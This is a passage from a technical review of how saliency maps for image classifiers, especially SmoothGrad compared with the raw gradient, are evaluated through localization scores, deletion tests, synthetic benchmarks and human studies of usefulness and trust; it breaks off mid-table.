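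The method came from a different explanation of why SmoothGrad works. Bykov and colleagues noticed that the recommended noise of 10% to 20% makes a network misclassify many of the noisy copies. They suspect that SmoothGrad not only cancels fluctuations but also collects strong gradients from the boundary between classes, since its noise moves the image towards that boundary. Adding noise to the weights instead moves the boundary towards the image.

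In the randomization test, maps from the original and randomized networks correlated slightly more for NoiseGrad and FusionGrad than for SmoothGrad. Bykov and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the weights and are satisfied that the correlation isn't 1. This is a weak criterion, since a map that hardly changed would also meet it.

They also measured faithfulness on the intact network by blacking out random sets of 32 pixels and correlating each set's total saliency with the drop in the class score. The table shows average correlations for handwritten digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs, classified by a small ResNet, and for ImageNet with a ResNet-18:

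| Map | Digits on photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.341 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.347 | 0.033 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.364 | 0.034 |
| FusionGrad | 0.370 | 0.041 |

All three averaging methods beat the raw gradient on both datasets, even though Muzellec and colleagues suspect that this kind of test favours grainy maps. But SmoothGrad's gain on the digits is tiny, and on ImageNet even the best map barely predicts which sets of pixels matter.

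## Localization scores and tests with a known answer

A localization score measures how much of a saliency map falls on the labelled object. It requires only a hand-drawn outline of the object, not altered images, retrained networks or random weights. Plain SmoothGrad tends to score higher than the raw gradient. A higher score indicates a more faithful map only if the classifier relies on the object, so some researchers build images or networks in which they know the relevant region in advance.

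### Scoring a map against an outline

Three localization scores are common:

- The pointing game checks only the brightest pixel of the map. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the outline, and the result is the share of images with a hit.
- Mass inside the object is the sum of the map's values inside the outline, divided by the sum over the whole image.
- Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the outline.

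Take a strip of eight pixels with the object on pixels 3, 4 and 5:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged map | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The raw map's brightest pixel, pixel 2, is a miss. The map has 48% of its mass (12 out of 25) inside the object, and two of its top three pixels lie on the object. The averaged map scores a hit, has 60% of its mass inside, and has all of its top three pixels on the object. A uniform map would have 37.5% of its mass inside, because the object covers three of the eight pixels, so large objects raise the share of mass inside for every method.

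The averaged map does better on all three scores, but if pixel 2 shows the highway that a car classifier relies on, the raw map is more faithful. No localization score can detect that reliance, because the outline is the same for every classifier.

### Raw gradient against SmoothGrad in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured localization and deletion on the same maps. It mainly describes backward passes as two-player games and derives new saliency methods from that description. Its baselines include the raw gradient and SmoothGrad. It tested a transformer, ViT-B/16, on 2,743 pairs of image and object class from Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with pixel-accurate object outlines. It also tested ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 565 outlined ImageNet photographs.

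The deletion test is pixel-flipping, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, about 1% of the image at a time, and records the original network's class score after each step. The figures below are averages over roughly the first fifth of the pixels, and lower is better.

| Network and images | Pointing game, raw | Pointing game, SmoothGrad | Pixel-flipping, raw | Pixel-flipping, SmoothGrad |
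|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Pascal VOC | 0.360 | 0.557 | 3.17 | 2.70 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.361 | 0.706 | 8.08 | 7.02 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.556 | 0.789 | 5.91 | 5.17 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.738 | 0.782 | 10.96 | 9.24 |

SmoothGrad improved both the pixel-flipping and pointing game scores in every row. The 95% confidence intervals for pixel-flipping don't overlap in any row, and those for the pointing game overlap only for VGG-16. Mass inside the object also rose, from 0.295 to 0.344 on Pascal VOC and from 0.411 to 0.517 for the same network on ImageNet. For VGG-16, it rose only from 0.522 to 0.533.

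SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies, with the noise level chosen from three options on separate images. The choice hardly mattered on Pascal VOC. The best level for localization (10% of the input range) gave 0.557 and 2.70, and the best level for deletion (15%) gave 0.555 and 2.67.

The networks were trained on ImageNet's classes, so each Pascal VOC class had to be matched with an ImageNet class, which limits what the Pascal VOC row can show. For a horse, the maps explain the score for "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, even if the animal in the picture is grey and the network predicts something else. The ImageNet rows don't have this problem.

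The paper ranks pixels by magnitude, so strongly negative pixels count as important, unlike in the ROAR results for SmoothGrad. But its formula for SmoothGrad is ambiguous. It defines the raw gradient map as the largest absolute value among the three colour channels and SmoothGrad as an average over noisy gradient maps, which could mean an average of either signed gradients or their absolute values. Opposite signs cancel only in the signed average, so the results are not clear evidence for the signed mean.

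### What the agreement supports

Localization and pixel-flipping scores don't have to agree. The Routing Game, one of the paper's own methods, has a setting that concentrates the map on fewer paths through the network. On ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, tuning the method for localization raised the mass inside the object from 0.509 to 0.711 but worsened the pixel-flipping score from 6.97 to 7.48. KernelSHAP, which switches patches of the image on and off and fits a linear model to the scores, had the best pointing-game result on Pascal VOC at 0.793, but its pixel-flipping score of 3.03 was worse than SmoothGrad's.

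When SmoothGrad improves on both tests, that is better evidence of faithfulness than a gain in localization alone. Deleting SmoothGrad's top-ranked pixels lowered the network's performance more than deleting the raw gradient's, as Smilkov and colleagues' explanation of the grain predicts.

For VGG-16, averaging barely changed how much of the map lay on the object, yet the pixel-flipping score clearly improved, so the gain can't come mainly from moving attribution onto the object. Averaging seems to have improved the ranking of pixels that were mostly in the right area already. Most of the improvement came after the first few steps, though. Over the first 5% of pixels, the score fell only from 14.47 to 14.12, with overlapping confidence intervals.

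The transformer shows the opposite pattern, with a large gain in localization. In its raw gradient maps for ImageNet, 41% of the mass lay on the object, but only 39% of the top 1,000 pixels did, and the brightest pixel did in only 36% of images. The top-ranked pixels were therefore slightly less likely to lie on the object than a pixel drawn at random in proportion to its score. For SmoothGrad, the three figures were 52%, 68% and 71%. Mehrpanah and colleagues had found that averaging left the grain of a ViT-B16's maps almost unchanged by their frequency measure, so a map's peaks can evidently move while its graininess stays about the same.

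### How much could smoothness explain?

A smoother map could score higher on both measures without containing more information about the model. Smoothing dims isolated bright background pixels, which helps in the pointing game, and makes masks more compact, which can help in removal tests.

*Playing the Network Backward* includes a check on the first effect. It averaged every finished map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels and repeated the pointing game on ImageNet:

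| Network | Raw gradient | Raw gradient, pooled | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.361 | 0.382 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.556 | 0.630 | 0.789 | 0.919 |
| VGG-16 | 0.738 | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.915 |

Pooling doesn't use the network, but it raised the score every time. On VGG-16 it lifted the raw gradient above ordinary SmoothGrad, so the unpooled scores alone could lead a reader to credit noise averaging with a gain that simple blurring also provides. On ViT-B/16 pooling the raw gradient gained only 2 points, compared with 34 for SmoothGrad, so the noisy copies must have contributed something that the single map did not contain. When both maps were pooled, SmoothGrad still scored higher on all three networks.

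Part of the gain from pooling comes from the scoring rule. After pooling, all 256 pixels in the brightest cell have the same top score, and the game counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. One attention-based method, TIBAV, already produces maps made of such cells. It scored 0.878 on ViT-B/16 under this rule, but 0.784 when the game drew a single pixel from the brightest cell. KernelSHAP, whose patches contain about a thousand pixels, dropped from 0.961 to 0.833.

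Smoothness is a poor explanation for the pixel-flipping results, because the smoothest maps did badly. Grad-CAM's coarse maps scored 12.47 on VGG-16 and 6.15 on ResNet-50, worse than the grainy raw gradient on both. The test doesn't retrain the network, and scattered holes may disrupt a network not trained on them more than one compact hole would. If so, the test favors grainy maps, and SmoothGrad improved despite that bias.

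The paper's selectivity score reverses that bias by deleting squares of 39 by 39 pixels in order of their total saliency. Grad-CAM now did better than SmoothGrad on both convolutional networks. SmoothGrad again beat the raw gradient on all three networks, scoring 5.03 against 6.03 on ViT-B/16, 4.43 against 5.03 on ResNet-50 and 5.77 against 6.47 on VGG-16 (lower is better). SmoothGrad therefore beats the raw gradient both when the test deletes single pixels and when it deletes large squares, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

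The object outlines could also come from the photograph and the architecture, as they do in an untrained network. This is unlikely on ViT-B/16, where the SmoothGrad map's rank correlation with the original was only 0.010 after the researchers randomized nearly all the convolutional and linear layers. On ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.233, compared with 0.148 for the raw gradient. The photograph and architecture may therefore contribute more to the outlines there, though reducing noise would by itself also raise the correlation.

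### Methods that did better

SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient but was far from the best method in the comparison. Five established alternatives had better scores than SmoothGrad on both the pointing game and pixel-flipping on Pascal VOC:

| Map, ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC | Pointing game | Pixel-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.360 | 3.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.388 | 3.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.557 | 2.70 |
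| LRP-γ | 0.591 | 2.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.602 | 2.31 |
| LRP-ε | 0.604 | 2.63 |
| GAE | 0.712 | 2.63 |
| TIBAV | 0.729 | 2.67 |

The three LRP methods use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. AttnLRP adapts the rules to the attention layers of transformers. GAE and TIBAV build their maps from the attention weights themselves. On pixel-flipping, LRP-ε, GAE and TIBAV were only slightly ahead of SmoothGrad, but LRP-γ and AttnLRP were clearly ahead. They also took about a tenth of a second per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for SmoothGrad's 50 copies.

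A user who wants a more faithful map of a transformer therefore has better options than averaging gradients. The comparison doesn't include SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, so it can't show whether either would have matched those options.

### Better localization, worse deletion

Localization and deletion tests give conflicting results for SmoothGrad in another recent comparison. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet networks, using 10% noise and 50 samples. To score localization, they rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of that region and the object's outline. IoU is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. They averaged the IoU over 19 thresholds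 from 0.05 to 0.95. In their deletion test, a lower score is better.

| Network | IoU, Integrated Gradients | IoU, SmoothGrad | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 0.388 | 0.514 |
| EfficientNet | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.477 | 0.544 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.467 | 0.560 |
| ViT-Base | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.649 | 0.798 |
| EVA-02 | 0.053 | 0.104 | 0.726 | 0.828 |
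| DeiT3 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.679 | 0.778 |

SmoothGrad located the object better on every network but did worse on every deletion test and on two tests that reveal pixels instead of deleting them. The pattern was the same on five more networks trained to recognise cat and dog breeds.

Both spikes and wrong locations lower this score. Suppose one background pixel has a value of 100 and every pixel on the object has a value of 4. After rescaling, the object's pixels have a value of 0.04, which is below all 19 thresholds, so the map's IoU is zero even though every other pixel is in the right order. If the spike shrinks to 8, the object's pixels rescale to 0.5 and pass about half the thresholds. Averaging shrinks spikes, so it can raise IoU without changing the ranking much.

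The results for IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients, fit this explanation. Its maps have a few extremely large values, and it had the lowest IoU on all six networks but ranked first or second in the deletion test on each. Myana and colleagues' proposed method, which limits these extreme values, did better than SmoothGrad on both measures.

The deletion results are harder to reconcile with those of *Playing the Network Backward*, where SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on pixel-flipping for all three ImageNet networks (for example, 7.02 against 7.93 on ViT-B/16). The conflict may come from how each comparison treats the sign of the attributions. *Playing the Network Backward* ranks pixels by magnitude. For Integrated Gradients, this puts pixels that lowered the class score near the top, and deleting them raises the score. Myana and colleagues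 delete pixels in descending order of attribution. If that order keeps the signs, it suits Integrated Gradients but puts some of SmoothGrad's influential pixels last. Each comparison may therefore have used the wrong pixel ranking for one of the two methods.

Neither result shows that averaging made a map worse. Myana and colleagues didn't test the raw gradient, and Integrated Gradients differs from SmoothGrad in more than the noise. They also applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, but reported only stability and noise for the combination.

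Their noise measure keeps only fine variation between neighbouring pixels. By this measure, SmoothGrad was cleaner than Integrated Gradients on all six networks, though it did worse on all six in the deletion test. They warn that less noise does not guarantee a more faithful explanation. As they define it, the measure also depends on a map's scale, so dividing all the map's values by 10 reduces its measured noise variance by a factor of 100.

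### Grids of photographs

With a known answer, testers don't have to guess which region the classifier uses. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) put four photographs into a two-by-two grid and asked for a map of one class. They measured the share of the map's positive values that fell on the photograph of that class. An even spread would give 25%. In the basic version, where the network sees the whole grid, positive values from the raw gradient and related methods were almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one.

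Even in the grid test, the correct map isn't fully known. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one can raise the score of the other, so a map that highlights both dogs may be correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version called DiFull, which cuts every connection between a class score and the other three photographs, so any nonzero value a map gives to those photographs is certainly wrong.

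The raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Adding noise to the image doesn't change this, and SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad would also give such a pixel zero. So this kind of test can catch other methods that wrongly credit disconnected pixels, but it can't show whether averaging helps.

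As an alternative to SmoothGrad that takes less computation, Rao and colleagues blurred the finished maps. On VGG11, blurring Integrated Gradients over a wide area raised its score above Grad-CAM's on the basic grid, where the correct answer is uncertain. On DiFull, where the correct answer is known, the blur lowered the score slightly because it pushed values across the border into photographs that could not have affected the output.

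The improvement may be more than cosmetic. Suppose the pixels of the right photograph have values of +3, −2, +3 and −2, and those of the wrong one have +2, −3, +2 and −3. If only positive values count, the right photograph gets 6 of the 10 points, a score of 60%. Averaging within each photograph gives +0.5 for the right one and −0.5 for the wrong one, which raises the score to 100%. Averaging adds no information, but it makes it easier to see that the right photograph raised the class score and the wrong one lowered it.

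Smoothing works only if the signs of the pixels' contributions are meaningful. When Rao and colleagues blurred maps made by multiplying the gradient by the image, wider blurs raised the localization score on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on VGG11 with batch normalization added. Batch normalization recentres the signals between layers around zero, and they argue that this scrambles the sign of each pixel's contribution. Whether smoothing brings out a real pattern can therefore depend on one design choice in the network.

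### Objects, scenes and questions

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) tests whether saliency maps follow a classifier that relies on the background. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every object appearing in every type of scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, using the same 100,000 images.

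They then tested whether each network relied on the object or the scene. With the object removed, the object network's accuracy fell to just under 10%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, while the scene network lost no accuracy. Replacing the scene with grey had the opposite effect. A faithful map should therefore assign more importance to the pasted dog for the object network than for the scene network. An ordinary localization score would be high for a map that highlights the dog for both.

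Yang and Kim's main score is the average saliency on the object for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network. A second score uses only the scene network and measures how often the pasted object receives less saliency than the background it covers. Removing the object made the scene network more confident in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly, so the object should receive less saliency than the background. Yang and Kim applied their scores to SmoothGrad, the raw gradient and several other methods, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the score.

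The first score rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so averaging can raise the score just by shrinking the largest values. Suppose the object's average value is 10 in one network's map and 5 in the other's, and the highest value in both maps is 100. After rescaling, the difference is 0.05. If averaging reduces that peak to 20 and leaves the other values unchanged, the difference becomes 0.25, even though the contrast between the networks is the same. The second score depends only on which of two values is larger, so this problem affects it less, although rescaling can still change it.

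CLEVR is a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes, with questions such as what colour a particular cylinder is. Almost nothing else in the scene reveals that colour, so a network that answers correctly must use the pixels showing the cylinder. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) turned this into a localization test in which the correct region depends on the question, so a map that highlights every shape regardless of the question will not score well.

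VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad on this test, although it had beaten SmoothGrad by a wide margin in ROAR. If VarGrad identified far more of what a network uses, it should also do better when the relevant object is known. It doesn't, which suggests that much of its lead in ROAR came from ROAR itself, perhaps from the signed ranking or the shape of the masks. The networks and tasks differ too much for this to be certain.

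When the benchmark measured how much of a map's mass fell on the right object, scores for the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and VarGrad varied widely. A few extreme pixels outside the object can ruin that score. Ranking the pixels reduces their effect, but SmoothGrad's results still varied widely. Noise-averaged maps can therefore be good on average but unreliable for a single picture. Relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation both did well with only one backward pass.

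### Removing parts of an artificial bird

FunnyBirds, another artificial dataset, makes it possible to check the model as well as the picture. Its birds consist of separate parts, such as a beak and wings, and a researcher can remove one part and measure how much the class score drops. The correctness score compares these drops with the total saliency on each part. It is ½ plus half the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Myana and colleagues report these results:

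| Network | Correctness, Integrated Gradients | Correctness, SmoothGrad | Completeness, Integrated Gradients | Completeness, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.590 | 0.545 | 0.862 | 0.810 |
| VGG16 | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.945 | 0.847 |
| ViT-B | 0.650 | 0.780 | 0.883 | 0.857 |

SmoothGrad had the best correctness score of the six methods compared on both VGG16 and ViT-B. Its scores correspond to rank correlations of about 0.42 and 0.56, respectively. On ResNet-50 the correlation is only 0.09, so the map gives almost no information about which parts most affect that network's output.

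Completeness combines several checks of whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction and whether the map avoids parts that the network ignores. SmoothGrad scored lower than Integrated Gradients on all three networks, partly because it assigned more importance to ignored parts. SmoothGrad can therefore rank the parts better and still highlight some that don't matter.

These scores sum the saliency over a whole part before comparing anything, which evens out much of the pixel-level noise in every map. They are therefore a fairer test of whether a method finds the right parts, but they don't show whether the order of pixels within a part means anything. SmoothGrad did well on two networks, but the comparison didn't include the raw gradient, so we can't confidently credit averaging for those results.

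## Human studies of clarity and usefulness

Researchers have asked people whether a saliency map looks clear, whether it makes them trust the model, and whether it helps them predict the model's answers or notice a defect in the model. A misleading map can look clear and increase trust, so only the prediction and debugging tasks provide evidence about faithfulness. That evidence is indirect, because a faithful map won't help people who can't read it.

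### Do people find averaged maps clearer?

Hardly anyone disputes that SmoothGrad's maps look clearer, but the claim rests mostly on Smilkov and colleagues' 2017 inspection of their own maps. Experiments in which outside viewers compare the clarity of averaged maps and raw gradient maps are hard to find. The paid raters in *NormLime* saw averaged maps, but these were made with SmoothGrad-Squared rather than plain SmoothGrad.

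Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, came close to such a comparison. They asked 54 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using maps and to explain each verdict. For a sound classifier, 40% of participants with SmoothGrad maps and 30% with raw gradient maps gave as a reason that the map highlighted the part of the image they had expected. Those participants were judging where the highlights fell, not how clean they looked, and the 10-point difference amounts to only about five of the 54 people.

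Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, compared saliency methods using a guessing game. A player first sees only the 5% of pixels that a map ranks highest and tries to pick the right food or animal from a list. After a wrong answer or an "I don't know", more pixels appear. A map does well if players recognise the object early. About 3,200 crowd workers played with maps from a ResNet-50, for 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal. Grad-CAM did best. The methods ranked much the same for food and animals, except for a slight difference between SmoothGrad and the raw gradient, so averaging didn't bring a large and consistent advantage.

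A faithful map can also score poorly in this game. Lu and colleagues note that a classifier may recognise an aeroplane by the sky behind it. A map that correctly showed this would reveal blue pixels first, which would give the player no clue to the object.

There is better evidence that people prefer clean maps in general. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students, all with at least a year of experience in computer vision, raw gradient maps for 20 small pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maps came from three networks: one with ordinary training, one trained to withstand adversarial changes, and one with the same adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's internal signals. The students saw the three maps side by side, and 58% picked the third network's map as the most comprehensible, 27% the second's and 15% the first's. They often called the ordinary network's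 maps "too noisy". They would probably prefer SmoothGrad maps to raw ones too, but the cleaner maps in this study came from changes to the network and its training, not from noise averaging.

*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) also did not test noise-averaged maps. In June and July 2025, its participants marked the parts of artworks they considered relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven saliency maps for each label.

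### Measuring noise by machine

Myana and colleagues adapted two noise estimators from image processing. The first slides a small filter over the map:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter returns zero where the map is flat, where it slopes evenly, and along straight horizontal or vertical edges, so it responds mostly to speckle. A single pixel of value 1 on an empty background produces squared responses that add up to 36, so the estimator divides the average squared response by 36. The second estimator cuts the map into patches, uses principal component analysis to find the patterns they share, and treats the remaining variance as noise.

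Both estimators give the negative base-10 logarithm of the noise variance, so a score one point higher means one tenth of the variance. The table lists the filter's score next to two measures of fidelity. The insertion test reveals pixels in ranked order and measures the network's confidence, while the information test restores them to a blurred image and measures the network's accuracy. Higher is better in every column.

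| Network | Noise score, Integrated Gradients | Noise score, SmoothGrad | Insertion, Integrated Gradients | Insertion, SmoothGrad | Information, Integrated Gradients | Information, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 6.59 | 10.14 | 0.395 | 0.183 | 0.684 | 0.401 |
| EfficientNet | 6.88 | 8.73 | 0.359 | 0.252 | 0.788 | 0.612 |
| MobileNetV4 | 5.97 | 7.85 | 0.169 | 0.077 | 0.602 | 0.409 |
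| ViT-Base | 7.22 | 9.26 | 0.535 | 0.367 | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| EVA-02 | 7.57 | 9.60 | 0.561 | 0.385 | 0.874 | 0.688 |
| DeiT3 | 7.16 | 9.59 | 0.644 | 0.429 | 0.851 | 0.607 |

By this estimate, SmoothGrad maps have 70 to 3,500 times less noise variance than Integrated Gradients maps, but they score worse on both fidelity tests on every network. This is consistent with the warning from Myana and colleagues that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They want users to report the noise score alongside fidelity and localization. We can't tell whether averaging caused the lower fidelity, because the comparison doesn't include the raw gradient.

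The noise score is also a doubtful measure of clarity, because it depends on the map's scale. A tenfold difference in scale changes the score by two points, but it isn't visible in the displayed heatmap. The two methods in the table usually differ by about two points, so scale could explain much of the gap.

The same problem affects the highest noise scores, which indicate the least noise. Myana and colleagues' own method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, follows the path from the baseline to the image and divides each change in the class score among the pixels, giving more to those with large squared gradients. It scored between 17 and 21 for noise and came first or second on every fidelity test, so a method can have a low noise estimate without sacrificing fidelity. But its weights add up to 1 over the whole image, so most of them are tiny, and tiny values raise the noise score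 regardless of how the map looks.

### Does a cleaner map earn more trust?

The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study not only chose the most comprehensible map but also rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They didn't know which network a map came from. We can compare their average ratings with the ROAD scores of the same kind of map (higher is more faithful) and the accuracy of the networks.

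| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Trust rose by more than a point while faithfulness barely moved, and the students trusted the accurate network less than the two that make about twice as many mistakes. The trust was deserved in one respect, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network was about 54% with adversarial training and 5% without. But the students couldn't have known that from the maps, and most users care first about accuracy on ordinary images.

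SmoothGrad doesn't change the network, so it can't make people prefer a less accurate one in this way. It could still raise people's trust in a given network without giving them a reason for it. Researchers could test this directly by showing people raw and averaged maps of the same correct and incorrect predictions, and checking whether averaging also raises trust in the incorrect ones.

### Predicting what the classifier will answer

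Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 participants online and gave each of them one kind of map throughout:

1. The participant studies five images, each with the classifier's answer and a map.
2. The participant then predicts the classifier's answers for seven new images, without maps.
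3. Both steps happen three times, for 21 predictions in all.

Hiding the maps during the prediction step matters because participants could otherwise read the answer off the map without having learned anything. They have to predict the classifier's output, not the true class, so liking a map that agrees with their own view of the picture doesn't help them.

One group saw no maps, and another saw control maps that mark whatever stands out in the photograph, without using the classifier. After screening, about 30 people remained in each group for each of three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong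 on half the images, so a participant who simply named the right animal would score 50%.

These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. SmoothGrad used 80 noisy copies.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Raw gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
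| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For huskies and wolves, SmoothGrad helped significantly compared with no map, but the raw gradient didn't. For leaves, both helped by the same amount. For foxes, none of the maps helped.

Colin and colleagues compared each kind of map with no map, but they don't report a test of SmoothGrad against the raw gradient. Their p-value of 0.034 for SmoothGrad's 12-point lead over no map implies a standard error of about 4 points. Its 8-point lead over the raw gradient is then about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among all eight groups.

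The researchers call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested. Only participants shown SmoothGrad maps did significantly better than the no-map group on both the husky and leaf tasks. However, Grad-CAM had a higher average score across the three tasks and a much higher score on the first.

They attribute the different results to the size of the features. A background is one large region, but jumps in the gradient break it into many small patches on the raw map, so a viewer can't tell whether the classifier uses the whole background or some intricate combination of details. Averaging joins the patches. The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins and margins, which are fine features, so the raw map was already readable. On this account, averaging helps people when the model relies on something large. Grad-CAM's blobs suit large features even better, which fits its result on huskies.

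The account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. No group saw a raw gradient map blurred to the smoothness of a SmoothGrad map, so we don't know whether averaging over noisy copies helped these viewers in any way that a simple blur wouldn't have. Participants with SmoothGrad maps were also no faster. They took 216, 269 and 244 seconds on the three tasks, while those with raw gradient maps took 208, 213 and 202 seconds.

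### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues also scored all six of their methods with a deletion test, and found at best a weak, and if anything negative, relation between that score and how much the maps helped people. Some of the most faithful methods by this test were among the least useful on huskies and leaves. An insertion test predicted usefulness no better, and neither did a third measure, which correlates the saliency of random sets of pixels with the drop in the class score.

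Given this result, researchers can't take a better deletion score as a sign that a map will help anyone. But the result doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant to usefulness. It rests on twelve data points, from six methods on two tasks where maps helped, and the deletion test has the weaknesses of any removal test without retraining. Viewers also have to understand a map before its faithfulness can matter.

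Colin and colleagues looked at two other possible predictors of usefulness. One was visual complexity, which they measured by compressing each map with JPEG, since speckled pictures compress badly. Simpler maps were more useful for telling huskies from wolves. The result for leaves was inconclusive, and complexity couldn't explain why every method failed on foxes.

The second predictor was how similar the highlighted regions look in the two classes. By a standard measure of perceptual similarity, SmoothGrad's regions were more alike for foxes (0.384) than for huskies and wolves (0.285) or leaves (0.286), and every other method also had a high value on foxes. Even a cleaner or more faithful saliency map shows only which regions the classifier uses, not what it detects in them. Highlighting the ears therefore helps little if a red fox's ears and a kit fox's ears look the same to the viewer.

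### Spotting a defective classifier

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of the participants had some experience with machine learning. They saw dog photographs with the classifier's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. Some classifiers had defects such as scrambled training labels or a randomized top layer. Participants rejected these classifiers regardless of which map they saw, mostly because the predicted breeds were plainly wrong.

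The maps mattered more for a classifier that recognised breeds by the background, for example Chihuahuas by blue sky, and that could therefore give the right answer for the wrong reason. The average ratings were:

| Classifier | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

A useful map should lead to a high rating in the first row and a low one in the second. Participants rated the defective classifier 1.79 points lower than the other with SmoothGrad and 1.53 points lower with the raw gradient, while those with Integrated Gradients slightly preferred the defective one. Ratings with SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did not differ significantly for either classifier (p = 0.815 and 0.137). No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether either map was better than no map.

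Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added that group. Two hundred participants rated dog classifiers on the same scale, with SmoothGrad maps, with one of two other kinds of explanation, or with the predictions alone. The researchers told some of them that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal and left the others unaware. These are the median ratings:

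| Classifier and participants | Predictions only | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, unaware | 4 | 4 |
| Sound, told | 3 | 4 |
| Relies on irrelevant signal, unaware | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on irrelevant signal, told | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was ineffective, because participants who saw its maps gave the defective classifier a median rating of 3, which is neutral and not a rejection. This is a strict standard. Only participants with TCAV, a method that tests a model for a concept the user names, rejected the classifier, and only when they knew about the signal. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps still rated the defective classifier lower than those who saw only predictions, though the difference was significant only among people who didn't know about the signal.

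The 2022 paper also suggests why the maps didn't help more. Adebayo and colleagues stamped a small text tag on the images and compared a classifier that had learned to rely on the tag with one that ignored it. They then used SSIM to measure how closely each map matched a perfect map that highlights only the tag.

| Images | Raw gradient, relies on tag | Raw gradient, ignores tag | SmoothGrad, relies on tag | SmoothGrad, ignores tag |
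|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
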